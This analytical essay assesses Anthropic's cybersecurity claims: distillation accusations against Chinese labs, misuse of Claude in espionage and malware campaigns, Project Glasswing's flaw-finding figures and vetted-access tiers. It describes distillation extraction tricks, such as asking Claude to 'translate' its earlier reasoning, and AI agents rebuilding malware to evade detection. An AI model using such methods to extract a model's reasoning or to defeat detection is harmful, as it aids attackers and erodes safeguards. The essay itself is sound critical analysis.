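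LeCun's specific accusation has little support in the report, where Anthropic calls for better safeguards, detection and sharing of threat information. Anthropic didn't ask for restrictions on open models there or at the congressional hearing that followed. It did ask for continued limits on chip exports to China, which would slow the Chinese developers that release many open models. So Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies that would help it commercially, though not the ones LeCun named.

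The disclosures about distillation fit his general charge better. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers can get some of Claude's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. Stopping this protects Anthropic's business directly, and the company has taken the matter to lawmakers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter described 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September report extended the accusations to seven Chinese labs and attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

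Anthropic doesn't explain why the two Alibaba totals differ. They cover overlapping but different periods, so outsiders can't tell whether the campaign grew enormously in July or Anthropic discovered more of the earlier traffic.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, the AI expert Tian Feng called Anthropic's distillation accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is a common technique across the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later as one of the seven labs.

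Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically foolish," 2026) makes a more careful objection. It argues that Anthropic uses the label "distillation attack" for three kinds of conduct: breaking the terms of service, opening accounts by fraud, and secretly forwarding users' requests to Claude. According to the essay, grouping them makes it easier to get a law against training on another model's answers, even though some of the conduct might only be a commercial dispute. The essay also complains that strong companies forbid others to learn from their models' outputs while defending their own training as legitimate learning.

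Anthropic accepts ordinary distillation as legitimate, but the cases it calls illicit differ considerably. Alibaba allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors. Fraud laws might cover Alibaba's case and privacy rules Moonshot's, while the purchase of transcripts raises a harder question about who may use a model's answers.

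The Huxiu essay also criticizes the Chinese labs' founders for focusing on what was technically possible and ignoring the political risk, and it praises ByteDance for forbidding distillation. So although the essay questions Anthropic's motives, it largely accepts that the conduct took place.

Anthropic's accusations also have official support in the United States. In the week of the September report, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to distill American models, CyberScoop reported. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American policy group SCSP, takes a similar view. The agencies' statement makes the accusations more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American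 developers, which have the same commercial interest.

Some of the information is useful whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from publishing it. Kimi users would want to know that their data may have gone to another company. In one case, an engineer's requests exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese firms. Other developers can learn from the extraction methods, such as asking Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic's broader safety argument is harder to assess. The company says that copied models lose Claude's safeguards and can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied conversations barely touch on those subjects. For the claim about dangerous skills, it cites its own research but gives no results.

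### How much the motive matters

The reports can be true even if Anthropic profits from them. Whether Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude does not depend on whether Anthropic wanted a law against distillation. And a security team that finds a published address in its records learns something useful, even if Anthropic published that address to attract customers.

Motive matters when readers have to take a company's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI did most of the work in some attack. A disinterested investigator might claim this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, so the investigator's claim should leave the reader 90 percent confident. A company that benefits from the claim might read unclear evidence more generously, and make the claim 95 percent of the time when it is true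 and 60 percent of the time when it is false. The company's claim should raise the reader's confidence only from 50 to about 61 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they help to explain why the missing indicators and the 80 to 90 percent figure caused so much trouble together. A company has less room to exaggerate in its own favor when others can catch its mistakes. Security teams could check any addresses Anthropic published, but nobody outside the company and its partners could check the percentage it gave for the GTG-1002 campaign. By the same reasoning, readers have grounds to put more trust in statements that Anthropic had little commercial reason to make, such as its admission that Claude gave the attackers passwords that didn't work.

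## The argument that attackers' capabilities should serve defenders

When it published the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing and releasing AI models if people can misuse them for attacks on this scale. It answered that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense." It expected sophisticated attacks to happen anyway, and it wanted Claude to help security teams detect them and prepare for the next ones.

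Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six weeks earlier, contains more of the reasoning. Together with what the company wrote in 2026, it gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The skills are dual-use. Someone who can find a flaw in order to fix it can also find it in order to break in.
2. The skills arrive as models improve in general, whether or not a developer aims for them.
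3. Other developers will soon have models with the same skills, and some may release them without good safeguards.
4. So a company that withholds the skills from defenders leaves the advantage to attackers.

Few critics deny that the same skills can serve both attack and defense. But the conclusion holds only if defenders gain as much from these skills as attackers do, and critics disagree about whether they do.

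General progress only partly explains Claude's ability to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic described that ability as a byproduct of building useful assistants. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's April announcement of its program for defenders, likewise attributes the far greater skills of Mythos Preview to its strength in coding and reasoning. But in 2025 Anthropic had also assigned researchers to make Claude better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favored attackers, such as writing malware. The resulting model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 76.5% of a set of hacking-competition challenges given ten attempts at each, about double the rate of a model from February 2025. It was much weaker at patching. Only 15% of its patches matched those of human programmers, though some of the others may also have worked.

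Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind in April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. OpenAI has since built GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists beside its own models in its cybersecurity results, so the prediction has held for at least one competitor. The prediction is also convenient for any developer, since each can cite the others as its reason to go ahead.

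Even if all three premises are true, they support giving the capabilities to defenders, not selling them to everyone. Anthropic's answer in November 2025 did not address this distinction, although GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's later decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organizations fits the argument better. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this a "differential access program."

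### Claude in security operations

Besides finding flaws, security teams do a lot of alert triage, which means reviewing the warnings from monitoring software and deciding which to investigate. Several security companies have built products on Claude Opus that triage alerts, identify threats and help fix flaws.

Anthropic's best example of threat detection comes from a bank in Project Glasswing. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Claude Code can also review software for security problems before a company releases it, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview the same way.

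Anthropic has published less about investigating attacks. Its team used Claude to analyze the GTG-1002 data, but the company didn't say how much time this saved or how often people had to correct the model. Those details matter because a defender who relied on the kind of mistakes Claude made for the attackers could waste hours on a false lead. Anthropic also recommended that security teams experiment with AI for incident response (containing an attack and repairing the damage), but gave no results for it.

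### Claude Security and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has two main ways of offering these skills to defenders without offering them to everyone. One is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model toward an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert is much less able to do that.

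Claude Security, a tool for business customers, uses Claude to scan code that the customer chooses. It returns a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The scans have run on a Mythos-class model since August 2026, but customers can't use that model for anything else through the tool. Anthropic says the tool scans code that the customer owns. Anthropic doesn't explain how it checks ownership, and a list of flaws in someone else's software would be valuable to an attacker.

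The other way is to vet the users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, including some that is legitimate. Security professionals can apply to the program to have some of the blocks removed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the program has had since October 2026.

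| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

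Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, and it normally keeps users' data to watch for misuse. Members must also replace their API keys at least every seven days, a sensible precaution given how many attackers in its threat reports used stolen keys.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest Mythos-class model. It costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has safeguards that restrict its use for cyber work. So Fable 5.2, the public version, has the same underlying cyber skills, and the defenders' advantage depends on how well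 its safeguards hold.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave over 40 more organizations that maintain critical software access to its model Mythos Preview. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

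After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By October the program had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The 10,000 figure covered only serious flaws, so comparing the two totals could overstate the growth.

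Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows how far the serious findings had progressed.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers found to be real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
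| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Reviewers had got through only 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws on the list (28%) because there were too few reviewers. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had to reproduce each flaw.

Reviewers rejected 165 of Mythos Preview's findings as false alarms, so 90.6% of those they assessed were real. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated, which left 62.4% confirmed as high or critical severity. The model was better at recognizing flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to the whole list and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable only if the findings reviewers assessed resemble the rest.

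Anthropic had told maintainers, the people who look after each project's code, about 530 serious flaws. It first had to check for existing fixes and write detailed reports, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. (The 530 also include flaws that Anthropic sent without review at maintainers' request, so they aren't simply a part of the 1,094.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic said this was because many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded.

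### Discovery outruns patching

Newer figures let readers test the first of those reasons. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and found 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. These totals include flaws of every severity, so the 629 can't be compared with the 75 from May.

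*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May. The 90 days for those reports ran out in August. Even if every patch counted in November had fixed one of these flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Some of the remaining reports were probably mistaken, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce, but lack of time can no longer explain most of the gap between reports and patches.

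One objection to the argument's conclusion is that defenders gain an advantage from finding a flaw only if they fix it, and users are safe only once they install the fix. Releasing a patch can increase the danger for people who install it late, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic largely accepts this objection. When announcing its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

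The problem is smaller when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. For open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, Anthropic has created a $35 million fund of Claude credits and a free scanning service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic says it will include suggested patches where it can.

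From January 2027, however, Anthropic will also give maintainers less time. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Publishing sooner makes some sense, because someone else may use a model to find the same flaw while the software's users don't know about it. But it puts more pressure on maintainers, who are already the bottleneck. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending large numbers of reports.

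Patching may also be the wrong priority. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Many of these attacks begin with a stolen password, which a patch can't stop. The paper recommends layers of defense, so that an intruder who exploits one flaw still can't reach the rest of the network. This weakens the case that finding flaws is AI's main benefit to defenders, though AI could help with the other layers too.

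### What outsiders can check

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in June 2026. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy," and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right about that, competitors had already caught up and Glasswing gave its partners no head start.

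Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. Instead, it publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each flaw's description. When it later reveals the flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that the missing data also undermines his claim about other models. But outside testers reported large gains with Mythos Preview, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

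In November the security company VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger where Anthropic lists these hashes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard, and more than 1,600 marked as duplicates. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are better evidence that Anthropic's totals count some flaws twice.

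VulnCheck also noted that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. This could mean that the flaws weren't very dangerous, or that defenders fixed them in time.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to judge the other nine. Outside firms had found 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real. Both results can be accurate, because OSS Scanner's reports leave more of the checking to maintainers, and because Anthropic counts a bug as real even when it falls outside what a project tries to protect against. One project is a small sample, but maintainers decide what gets fixed, so their judgment is a better guide than the firms' to how useful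 the reports are.

Organizations outside Glasswing also depended on what its members shared. At the launch, Anthropic said partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able," and it promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned. Glasswing members are now moving to Specialized Access, and the rules for all three tiers expressly allow members to report flaws they find in other people's software. Outsiders should also get Anthropic's own findings sooner under the shorter publication deadlines.

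Anthropic still chooses who gets access. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) described selective access as a new center of power in the security industry. If defenders should have attackers' capabilities, someone has to decide who counts as a defender. The October expansion eased this problem by admitting individual researchers and open-source maintainers. Members can still lose access for reasons beyond their control, as Glasswing partners did on 12 June, when Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 after a US export control order. Anthropic later restored the model to a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

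### GTG-20006 and the cost of detection

Some of the best evidence against the argument comes from Anthropic's own September 2026 report. Each new detection used to slow attackers down, but the Russian group GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product caught it. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders."

If a security company takes a day to detect new malware and attackers take two weeks to rebuild it, the malware works for one day in fifteen. If agents can rebuild it in an hour, it works for 24 hours out of every 25. Some of the group's malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so a new detection might not have reached them.

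This challenges the assumption that a dual-use skill helps both sides equally. Anthropic limited its conclusion to static detections, which look for fixed features such as a file's fingerprint, and said attackers could outpace them "at least in theory." Defenders can also watch for behavior, since a program that steals passwords from a browser has to read them somehow, however often its developers rebuild it.

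The group did all this with Claude models that Anthropic sells to the public, so restricting Mythos-class models would not have stopped it. The case therefore again raises the question, asked in November 2025, of why Anthropic releases models that can be used this way. Pointing to programs for vetted defenders does not answer it.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They couldn't handle these weaknesses like an ordinary software flaw. They told the US government first, named no algorithms, and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

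A developer can tell the maintainers about an ordinary flaw, wait for a patch and then publish, but a widely used form of encryption has no single maintainer, and replacing it in every product that uses it can take years. The weaknesses don't affect an existing replacement, the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement from three days earlier on the transition to post-quantum cryptography, and both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Other organizations can start switching without knowing what the models found, though they can't tell which of their systems are most exposed.

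Schneier's complaint about trust applies here too, but this time an outside body has checked the discovery. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed it was new and valid. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which also supports the premise that skills like these soon spread. A third developer's model may find them as well, so withholding the methods may not protect anyone for long.
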